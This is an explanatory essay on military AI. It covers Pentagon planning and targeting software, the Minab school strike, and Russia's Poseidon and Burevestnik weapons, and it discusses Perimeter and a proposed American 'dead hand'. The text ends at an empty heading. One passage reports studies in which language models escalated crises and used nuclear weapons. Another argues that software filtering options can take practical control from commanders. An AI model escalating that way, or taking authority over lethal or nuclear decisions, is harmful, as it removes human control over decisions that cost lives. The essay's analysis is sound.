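Suppose a commander has a month to cut off an enemy army's supplies. Intelligence officers work out where the depots, bridges and air defences are and how the enemy will probably react. Planners then write several courses of action. They might propose bombing the railway bridges immediately and accepting losses to air defences, or destroying the radars first and bombing the bridges in the third week.

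The staff plays each option against officers acting as the enemy and compares the results. Suppose the first option scores 9 for speed and 3 for safety, while the second scores 5 and 6. The first wins by 12 to 11 if both count equally, but the second wins by 17 to 15 if safety counts double. Whoever chooses the weights can therefore determine which option wins before the commander sees a plan.

The commander picks an option, and the staff turns it into orders that tell each unit what to do and why. The staff starts revising those orders almost at once, because a bridge bombed on Tuesday may carry trains again by Friday.

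Software would gain authority over the campaign if it set the weights, adopted a plan or changed the plan's aims without a person having to agree.

### From Maven to the Agent Network

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to solve a tactical problem. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat, and the Pentagon wanted software to find those signs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that good image recognition was not enough while analysts still had to turn between eight unconnected screens.

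The current version, the Maven Smart System from the American software company Palantir, combines many kinds of data and can recommend military moves, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was added to it in late 2024. Commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. The Pentagon later cancelled Anthropic's contract in a dispute over limits on Claude's use.

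In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, moved to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Every combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In May Stanley counted over 50,000 users.

Thunderforge is more directly about planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the Thunderforge contract, to build agents that help plan campaigns and allocate resources across a theatre of war, first for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's paper *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to go further and rethink staff structures and "the balance between human judgment and machine speed at every echelon". Scale AI sells agents, so it has an interest in this advice. Neither it nor the Pentagon seems to have published a comparison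 of Thunderforge's plans with those of an ordinary staff.

The Agent Network has the broadest scope, covering both the operational and the tactical level. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made it one of seven leading projects in its January AI strategy. It develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it).

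The Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy does not specify which decisions a person must make. It also does not withdraw the Pentagon's earlier preference for human control, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out.

Each of the seven projects was due to give its first demonstration by early July 2026. Stanley's testimony in May suggests that the work was still at an early stage. The US command in the Pacific, which co-leads the Agent Network, was working on a tool for decisions about supplies and risk. Stanley's office was also developing an "Agentic Warfighting" project with the command in Europe. He reported that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through its general platform, GenAI.mil, but his examples, searching the US legal code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, are much narrower tasks than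 running a campaign.

Language models have made the most visible difference in writing orders. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), a Pentagon official said the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write corps and division orders for Latin America in about six weeks, a task that usually takes nine to 12 months.

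Software now does much of the sorting of intelligence. In the later steps it mostly drafts or suggests, and people still choose the plan.

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Sorts images and signals, and marks possible targets | Decide what to look for and whether to believe the result |
| Courses of action | Drafts options in trials and prototypes | Set the mission, and add or reject options |
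| Comparison | Can rank targets and, in experiments, plans | Set the weights and choose a plan |
| Orders | Drafts the text | Correct and sign it |
| Revision | Points out changes and suggests new targets | Decide whether to change the plan or its aims |

### Faster plans, and how many of them work

The US Air Force has compared software with people in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second experiment, held in 2025, software from several companies had to match available weapons to targets. The Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, with a similar error rate. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

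That is 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to review what one program produced in that hour. Software therefore has to pick the few options that anybody will see, and how it picks them matters more than how many it generated.

In the third experiment, human teams typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were workable. Software was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best program's options were workable. The comparison favors the software because it sets the best software against typical people.

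In one experiment, software produced ten options within seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. A Space Force general said in September 2025 that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

DASH's problems were also much smaller than planning a campaign. An expert can check fairly quickly whether an aircraft has the range and the weapon to hit a particular ship. But planners may not learn until after the war, if ever, whether it was right to spend two weeks attacking radars before moving on to bridges.

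Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer came closer to campaign planning in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a CSIS study. They tested three designs for a staff of people and AI agents on versions of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan. They preferred an "adaptive" design, in which people and agents keep revising the plan together, over designs with more fixed roles. This advice is useful to a headquarters that has already decided to use agents, but the study doesn't show that such a staff would beat an ordinary one against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

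Armed forces seem to have used AI far more for finding targets than for other staff work. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), still calls AI's role in military decision-making "untapped".

Researchers have also let language models make strategic decisions in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three newer models play against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games, and no model chose an option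 to give way. These results are a good reason not to let such models decide on escalation, though they are poor evidence of how often a real crisis would end this way. Payne designed the games around nuclear confrontation, the models had nothing at stake, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

### Targets in the war with Iran

The United States began its attack on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). For *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), the news site Task & Purpose authenticated a sworn declaration by Stanley. In it, Stanley wrote that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.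 By mid-May the total had passed 13,000.

The first day's pace was one target every 86 seconds, but nobody had to choose targets that fast, because planners can prepare the opening attacks of a war months or years ahead. The Washington Examiner, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets came from software, how many from older lists, and how many from officers who used Maven only as a map.

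Software may also have started to influence the order of attacks. In March a defence official said the military might use generative AI to rank targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the result, according to a summary in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). The order of attacks is an operational matter, so a language model that did this would be advising on the campaign.

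Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different steps. Neither measures how long a person looked at a target before approving it, which is the figure that matters most for human control. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven, so he has a reason to present it favourably.

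An older comparison gives a rough idea of the change in human attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that several years ago, a 20-person team from the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. As an illustration, if each team had to process 1,000 targets a day and everyone worked 12 hours, the 2,000 people could spend 24 hours of work on each target, and the 20 people about 14 minutes. Much of the time saved had been spent copying and relaying data, so human scrutiny may have fallen by less than a hundredfold. But any human check that a building's recorded use is still correct would have to fit within those 14 minutes.

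On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The error long predates Maven's use in this war. The Chinese news outlet ifeng (2026), citing American media, reports that US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

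Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed poor intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The staff therefore seem to have relied on a check that Maven's maker had never promised. Such reliance is a form of automation bias, and it would have been dangerous even with plenty of time for each decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. That could well be true, but the person may not have known about the school.

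The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress were demanding them. Without the findings, it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. We also can't work out an error rate from one known disaster among 13,000 targets. If 1 percent were wrong, there would have been 130 mistakes, and outsiders might never hear of most of them.

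After the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, American commanders barred them from firing without specific approval. After Minab, by contrast, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This may be sensible, since software can compare thousands of old files with new images, which people had failed to do for at least seven years. The added AI also gives officers another automated check to rely on.

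### The revised targeting doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to allow AI a larger role, according to a summary by the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). At present, an operator always makes the decision. The new doctrine allows for a move to systems in which AI starts the action and a person supervises, which would put the person on the loop instead of in it. The Pentagon's reasons are the speed of future combat and the progress of America's adversaries, which may require "fully autonomous" systems.

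The document is probably *JP 3-60*, the U.S. military's joint targeting manual. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records that the Air Force released its own targeting manual on 1 May with changes from *JP 3-60*, including 50 revised definitions. The newsletter's summary covers protecting civilians and the procedures for fast-moving targets, but does not mention AI. This suggests that the passage Bloomberg found was a small part of the revision.

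The passage matters because officers learn their jobs from doctrine, but it describes something the armed forces may need in future and does not authorise any particular system. A Pentagon official responded that the technology now in use does not select and attack targets by itself. Even if a headquarters followed the new text fully and delegated attacks on particular targets, people could still decide the campaign's purpose and which kinds of target took priority.

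### Who framed the choice?

Software could gain influence over campaigns without anyone changing a rule. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI systems filter what commanders see and shape which options look feasible. They expect this to change who holds authority in practice.

Suppose software generates 300 plans, discards 297 and shows the commander three. All three attack the radars first, because the software gives heavy weight to aircraft losses. The commander studies them carefully and approves the second. The commander has exercised full formal authority but never considered attacking the bridges first, which might have ended the war two weeks earlier. If the enemy's movements then force a new choice every three hours, the staff will have even less time to examine the discarded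 plans.

David Deptula, the main planner of the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. The example shows how hard that distinction can be to apply. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough for control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

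A defender of these tools can reply that staffs have always framed the options. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army only against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that the army could not change its plan for an attack in the west at such short notice. Staff officers had left the Kaiser with a single option. A tool that offers three plans in ten seconds, and more on request, might give a leader greater control. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran.

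This reply is right that framing by itself is nothing new, but commanders know their staff in a way they may not know the software. After two years, they may have learned that one planner always underestimates supply problems, and another planner may object to those estimates. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all overlook the same problem. The Pentagon's January strategy also calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, so officers who have just learned where one model's plans go wrong may have to start again with its successor.

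Researchers could test whether the difference matters by giving 90 commanders the same mission. Thirty would get options from a human staff, 30 from one AI system, and 30 from another. Each set of options would include a plan with a hidden flaw, such as tankers that cannot reach the aircraft they must refuel. Half of each group would get an hour to decide and the other half ten minutes.

If commanders found the flaw and asked for other options about equally often in all three groups, the defenders would be right that machine framing is like staff framing. If they found the flaw much less often in the machines' plans, especially when they had ten minutes, the software would have influence that a human staff does not. If the two AI groups ended up with very different campaigns for the same mission, the choice of supplier would partly determine how the war was fought.

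Records from real headquarters could provide some of this evidence, such as how long officers spend on each recommendation, how often they replace the top-ranked option, and whether the time per decision falls as the list grows. Armed forces have more often measured speed. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, a review of research on AI in targeting, calls time the most compelling measure of performance. The January strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy their tools and how long their operational cycles take, though a staff would also shorten its cycle if it stopped checking the software's plans.

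## What does Russia's Poseidon torpedo leave to a machine?

Russia designed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, to cross an ocean and explode off an enemy's coast. People may make the whole decision to attack at launch and then be unable to change it for days. With planning software, by contrast, people can still approve each strike even when the software influences a whole campaign.

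### What Russia has built

In November 2015 Russian television showed a page of plans for the weapon, supposedly by accident. The plans described making an enemy's coast unusable for a long time by contaminating it. President Vladimir Putin announced the programme in March 2018.

Nearly all of Poseidon's performance figures come from Russian officials and media, or from reports that don't name a source. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives a range and depth that the weapon "is said to have". India's Free Press Journal takes its speed figure from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Rediff's *Russia tests nuclear-powered submersible drone with unlimited range* (2025) relays Putin's description of the reactor.

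| Property | Figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10,000 km, or unlimited | Unnamed sources for the first figure, Putin for the second |
| Maximum depth | 1,000 m | Unnamed sources |
| Speed | Up to 200 km/h | Russian state media |
| Reactor | 100 times smaller than a strategic submarine's | Putin |
| Warhead | 2 megatons, or up to 100 | An unnamed Russian defence-industry source in 2018, and earlier speculation in the Russian press |

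Two megatons is about 130 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A 100-megaton warhead would be twice as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded. No Russian official seems to have confirmed the 100-megaton figure.

Russia has tested Poseidon from the submarine *Belgorod*, but the first submarine designed to carry it operationally is *Khabarovsk*, which reportedly holds six. Nilsen writes that *Khabarovsk* was due to join the navy in 2020 but first put to sea on 17 August 2026. At the end of October 2026, the head of a Russian naval support association told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that it would join the fleet soon. Russia is building a sister vessel, *Orenburg*, and plans a third.

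The torpedo is also late. Putin said in 2024 that its tests were in their final stages, according to The New Times. On 26 July 2026 he told sailors that Russia was "moving towards" putting it on combat duty, RIA Novosti reported.

The most important known test took place on 28 October 2025, according to TWZ. Putin said that for the first time a submarine had launched Poseidon with its booster engine and that the reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time". The defence publisher Janes, in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025), calls the test a separation trial. Even if Putin's account is accurate, the test did not show that Poseidon can find its way across an ocean.

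### From launch order to detonation

Suppose Russia's president orders an attack on the American naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. The crew of the submarine *Khabarovsk* enters the target and launches a Poseidon, which then travels with nobody on board to correct it.

| Step | Who or what must handle it | What Russia has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and ordering the launch | People, as far as anyone knows | Whether a captain could have permission in advance |
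| Starting and running the reactor | Software | What happens after a fault |
| Navigating | Software | How it corrects its errors |
| Avoiding obstacles | Software | Whether it also evades pursuers |
| Cancelling the attack or changing the target | People, if a message can reach it | Whether it can receive messages |
| Waiting near the target | Software, if the design allows waiting | Whether it does |
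| Detonating | Software | Which conditions have to hold |

Navigation has to be automatic because satellite signals don't reach a submerged vehicle. Poseidon presumably works out its position from its own movements, and the errors add up, so a drift of 1 kilometre a day would put it 7 kilometres off after a week. It could correct the drift by using sonar to compare the seabed with a stored map, but the sonar pulses might reveal its position.

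Humans could help even less with avoiding obstacles. If the sonar could detect a rock 500 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 200 km/h would have 9 seconds to turn. Deep water contains few obstacles, but the sea off much of the American east coast is less than 200 metres deep for 100 kilometres or more. To approach that coast, Poseidon would have to leave the depths that protect it and pass among ships and wrecks.

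The conditions for detonation matter most. The simplest rule would be to explode at a set position, but designers would also have to decide what the software does if it cannot confirm its position, or if a net traps the vehicle off Iceland. A cautious design would disarm the warhead. A design intended to make retaliation certain might detonate it anyway and kill people in a country that had no part in the war. In both designs, software would determine whether the conditions had been met, possibly a week after anyone last checked the situation. Ordinary fuses also determine this, but rarely after so long.

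### A ceasefire on Thursday

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight either. The United States puts self-destruct devices on its test missiles but not on those armed for war, partly because an enemy might learn to trigger them. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the war has little time to change before it lands.

Poseidon's journey could be far longer. For an 8,000-kilometre route, roughly the distance by sea from the Barents Sea to Norfolk, the time is the distance divided by the speed:

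- At 200 km/h, the speed in Russian media, it takes 40 hours.
- At an assumed cruising speed of 50 km/h, it takes 160 hours, or 6 days and 16 hours.

The slower speed may be more realistic for most of the trip. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so travelling at 200 km/h takes about 64 times as much power as at 50 km/h, and would also be much noisier. *Khabarovsk* could shorten the trip by sailing closer before launch, but that would put its crew at more risk.

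Suppose the launch is at noon on Monday and the two governments agree a ceasefire at noon on Thursday. At 200 km/h, Poseidon would have exploded at 4 a.m. on Wednesday. At 50 km/h, it would still have 4,400 kilometres and more than three and a half days to go. Russia's leaders may badly want to stop it. If they can't, they must either warn the Americans, perhaps giving them the route, or let a nuclear explosion break the ceasefire.

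Russia may be physically able to recall Poseidon after launch. No radio order could reach the torpedo at a depth of 1,000 metres, but it could rise at set times and listen for a short order from Russia's low-frequency transmitter. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon has a receiver.

The designers would also have to decide what the torpedo does when it receives no signal. If it stops, an enemy can save its cities by destroying the transmitter, which is a large fixed target. If it continues, the weapon still works after the transmitter is gone, but then nobody can call it off. The second choice seems more likely for a weapon of retaliation, because it would be used after an attack that might well have destroyed the transmitter.

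Someone also has to collect a recalled Poseidon, with its nuclear warhead and running reactor, or disarm the warhead and sink the vehicle with the reactor still inside.

A government can avoid most of this by waiting. Poseidon is so slow that launching it in the first hour would bring little advantage. Russia's leaders could instead keep it aboard a hidden submarine for days while they found out whether the war was over, and they could still call off the attack by ordering the crew not to launch.

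### Burevestnik

Burevestnik, a Russian cruise missile, is also powered by a reactor. TASS's *Russia’s Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile covers 8,700-mile distance* reports that General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. At that average speed, about 930 km/h, an 8,000-kilometre flight would take under nine hours.

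The missile could also stay in the air much longer. The Associated Press's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026) describes it as able to loiter for days and attack from an unexpected direction. Radio works normally in the air, so giving the missile new orders should be much easier than giving them to Poseidon. Some non-nuclear cruise missiles, such as later versions of the American Tomahawk, can already change targets in flight.

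If a missile can loiter, it matters what it does when no further order arrives. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert flew towards the Soviet Union but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to attack. Russia could give Burevestnik the same rule, and people would then still decide, until late in the flight, whether it attacked. If the missile instead attacked unless somebody stopped it, a broken radio could lead to a nuclear strike even when Russia had launched the missile only as a precaution.

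Russia may not have decided what to leave to a machine. After the October test, Putin said the armed forces still had to work out how they would use the nuclear-powered cruise missile (Liang and Karamitsu 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). In August 2026, aircraft and ships gathered around the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, apparently to monitor further tests (Nilsen 2026, *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*).

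Bringing such a missile back would be dangerous. In August 2019 an explosion involving a Burevestnik prototype killed five scientists. American officials later said Russia had been recovering the missile from the seabed.

North Korea claims to have a smaller nuclear underwater drone, Haeil. Its state media announced in April 2023 that one version had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours, an average of about 14 km/h. South Korea's military suggested that these claims were exaggerated or invented, so Haeil adds little evidence on this question.

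### Missile defence and retaliation

Putin presents both Russian weapons as an answer to American missile defence. In the early 2000s, the United States left the treaty that limited such defences. The Associated Press explains that Russian planners fear an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles, and American interceptors would then stop the few that Russia fired back. A torpedo would avoid those interceptors.

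This reasoning is coherent, but present US defences are far from able to stop a Russian retaliatory strike. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 percent of 1,550 Russian warheads, the limit in the treaty that expired in February 2026. About 78 would survive. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and even if each one stopped a warhead, 34 would get through. Poseidon makes more sense as insurance against much larger missile defences in the future.

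Nilsen calls Poseidon a second-strike weapon. This fits its speed, since it is too slow to destroy missiles in their silos before the enemy fires them. But a quiet vehicle could also approach a naval base before a war and explode without warning. Russian officials have not limited it to retaliation either. According to RIA Novosti, Putin said in 2018 that it could carry conventional or nuclear warheads and attack aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal targets.

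### How useful would it be?

Several Western analysts doubt the weapons' military value. One expert told the Barents Observer, Nilsen's newspaper, that Poseidon is primarily a psychological weapon. Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026) reports that analysts think Russia probably exaggerates Poseidon's abilities. Sidharth Kaushal, in RUSI's *Putin's 'unbeatable' nuclear-powered missile has several serious drawbacks* (2025), calls Burevestnik complex and "error-prone" and suggests that Moscow may see it as a bargaining chip, though it has not yet led to a new treaty.

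The head of the naval support association told Sputnik that Poseidon's explosion could produce a 200-metre wave. The tsunami of December 2004 carried energy equal to roughly 5 megatons of TNT. If 5 percent of a 2-megaton explosion went into waves, they would carry 0.1 megatons, a fiftieth of the tsunami's energy. Even without a 200-metre wave, the explosion and fallout would devastate a port city.

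But Russia can already destroy port cities with ballistic missiles. *Khabarovsk* has a shortened version of the hull of Russia's Borei-class submarines, which carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each. Russia is building a large submarine to carry six slow weapons when a similar one can carry up to 96 faster warheads. The analysts seem right that Poseidon adds little today, though it would matter more if missile defence improved greatly.

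### Does the machine decide?

The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy called Poseidon an "autonomous torpedo", and many news reports do the same. The term fairly describes how it travels. But if people choose a target such as Norfolk before launch, Poseidon does not select the target itself, so it does not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. It carries out a human decision, as a ballistic missile does, but over a much longer time and in a much less predictable environment.

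An aircraft carrier would be harder to attack this way. A carrier moving at 55 km/h could be 2,200 kilometres away after 40 hours, somewhere in an area of 15 million square kilometres. Poseidon would need fresh information from people, or it would have to search for the carrier and decide which ship matched. If it searched, it would have engagement authority with a nuclear warhead, even though choosing a ship is normally a tactical decision. Launching from nearby would reduce the problem, but the carrier could still move 110 kilometres in two hours. There is no public evidence that Poseidon can conduct such a search.

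Russia could also order a Poseidon to attack only under certain conditions, which would leave the final decision to its software. For example, Russia might send one to wait off Norfolk during a crisis and explode after ten days without a message from Moscow. The software would then treat silence as proof of an attack on Russia, much as the Soviet Perimeter system looked for signs of one, but a failed antenna would cause the same silence. Nothing public shows that Russia plans this. On the available evidence, Russia leaves only the execution of a nuclear attack to Poseidon and Burevestnik. People make the decision, though they might have no way to reverse it.

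## Has any state let machines decide on retaliation?

Poseidon is slow enough that Russia's leaders could wait before launching it, but only if they are alive to give the order. A nuclear war might begin with a decapitation strike, an attack on the capital and the command bunkers that could leave the victim's missiles intact but nobody with the authority to fire them. A government that fears this has a reason to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack, even though the warning may be false. It can instead authorize people or a machine in advance, so that retaliation no longer depends on the leaders' survival.

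### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Burr (2001) traces the first decisions to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved instructions for using the weapons in air defence. In late 1959 he also authorised top commanders to respond rapidly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

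The most likely emergency was a first strike on the United States that left the president and the Pentagon unable to communicate. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes the instructions' phrase for this, "immediate communications have become impossible." The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the version for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. One of its provisions applies when a nuclear attack has in fact occurred and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

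A machine could check both conditions, an explosion and silence from superiors, but the general still had to use judgment. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft) summarises a 1957 draft that limited any attack to the weapons and military targets that were "necessary" and required an immediate report to the president. National Security Archive documents show that Eisenhower also worried that commanders would pass the authority further down, for example to the head of a single army in Europe.

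Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions. During the Clinton administration, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of them still existed. In a related arrangement, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union automated much more of the process. It began developing a system called Perimeter in 1974 and put it into operation in 1985. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), they were a test of Perimeter. The first missile apparently broadcast the order that launched the second.

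John Borrie and Petr Topychkanov describe Perimeter differently in separate chapters of Boulanin's essay collection *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019).

| Step | Borrie | Topychkanov |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders send a preliminary command in a crisis | People alert the system, or its sensors do |
| Signs of attack | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure readings | Data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space |
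| Contact with leaders | The system checks whether its links to them still work | It asks the General Staff for a yes or no, then the "nuclear briefcase", then any command centre of the missile forces |
| If nobody answers | Authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker | The system starts the retaliation |
| Launch | The officers fire command missiles, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces | The same missiles broadcast the orders |

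Borrie calls the system he describes the Dead Hand and uses the name Perimeter only for the command missiles. Beudot explains in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the broadcast can reach missiles whose crews are dead. Beudot says there are three duty officers in the bunker.

Borrie's and Topychkanov's accounts differ crucially on what happens when nobody answers, with silence giving three officers a choice in Borrie's but counting as permission in Topychkanov's. Topychkanov insists that Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, because authorised people can see each change of status and cancel it, but adds that the design also allows fully automated operation. The power to cancel is little use in the situation Perimeter exists for, when all of those people are dead or cut off.

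The officers may also have had little choice. Superiors had drilled them to follow a checklist, and refusing would have meant disobeying leaders who had just died in a nuclear attack. Still, unlike a relay, one of them could have refused.

### Was it ever fully automatic?

Blair wrote that Perimeter enabled thousands of warheads to launch automatically. A later opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic". *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a standard reference book from 2001, concluded that only the command missiles ever went into service. But in 2009 Yarynich described a complete system and said that Russia kept upgrading it.

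The semi-automatic version seems most likely, since it fits both the accounts of officers in a bunker and the long Soviet reluctance to leave such judgments to machines. No public evidence proves whether the Soviet Union ever switched on a version that could launch without anyone's consent.

Russia froze Perimeter in 1995 but did not dismantle it. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces announced the system was working again, and in 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said Russia had improved it. Both men had reason to want Americans to believe them. Yesin also warned that Perimeter would be ineffective if the United States based medium-range missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons would survive for it to launch. Outsiders don't know whether Perimeter is switched on in peacetime, which steps now require a person, or whether Russia has added any AI.

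### Why a dead hand might calm a crisis

Perimeter may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they did not have to launch on a warning that might be wrong. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not confirm or rule out an attack. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust. Perimeter would not have launched on such an error, because it waited for actual explosions.

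The system could still have responded wrongly to a real explosion. If terrorists set off a stolen warhead in Moscow, the sensors would detect a nuclear blast and the links to the leadership would go dead, but neither would show who was responsible. In Topychkanov's account, a command centre outside Moscow could answer "no", while in Borrie's, three officers underground would have to work out what had happened. A system without either safeguard would attack whichever country its planners had chosen years earlier.

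The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. The system could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly deter Americans who didn't know it existed. The United States had its own command missiles but never connected them to an automatic trigger, for fear of an accident.

### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019) that the United States consider automating its response to a nuclear attack. They argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time a president has to detect an attack, decide and give orders. A ballistic missile from a submarine takes about 15 minutes to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

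In their design, the president would choose responses to various attacks in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fit, and order it. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, since the system would assess the incoming threat itself. It might also act before anything had exploded, so it would lack Perimeter's main protection against false alarms.

That protection matters because false alarms have happened in the United States too. Early on 3 June 1980, American commanders told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that 220 Soviet missiles were coming, then raised the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm, caused by the failure of a computer chip worth less than a dollar. Software might have caught the fault faster than people did, but only if its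 designers had anticipated that fault or a similar one.

The six-minute figure also applies to fewer attacks than it seems to. At Mach 5, about 1.5 kilometres per second at high altitude, a missile covers 540 kilometres in six minutes, so Russia would have to launch it from a submarine or ship near the American coast to hit the United States in that time. Hypersonic gliders launched on long-range missiles don't arrive much sooner than ordinary warheads, though they are harder to track.

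O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Lowther and McGiffin themselves list three alternatives: building forces that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains; striking first on strong warning; and stationing missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. The first is perhaps the best answer. It is expensive, and it means accepting that many Americans would die before any reply, but if enough weapons and commanders survive, nobody needs to decide within six minutes. American submarines already provide much of this ability to survive. The weak point is getting a valid order to them, which predelegation or better communications could address without a machine choosing the response.

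Lowther and McGiffin also admit that AI is "no panacea." They mainly demand that Washington take the shrinking decision time seriously, whichever option it chooses.

### Enhancing decisions without making them

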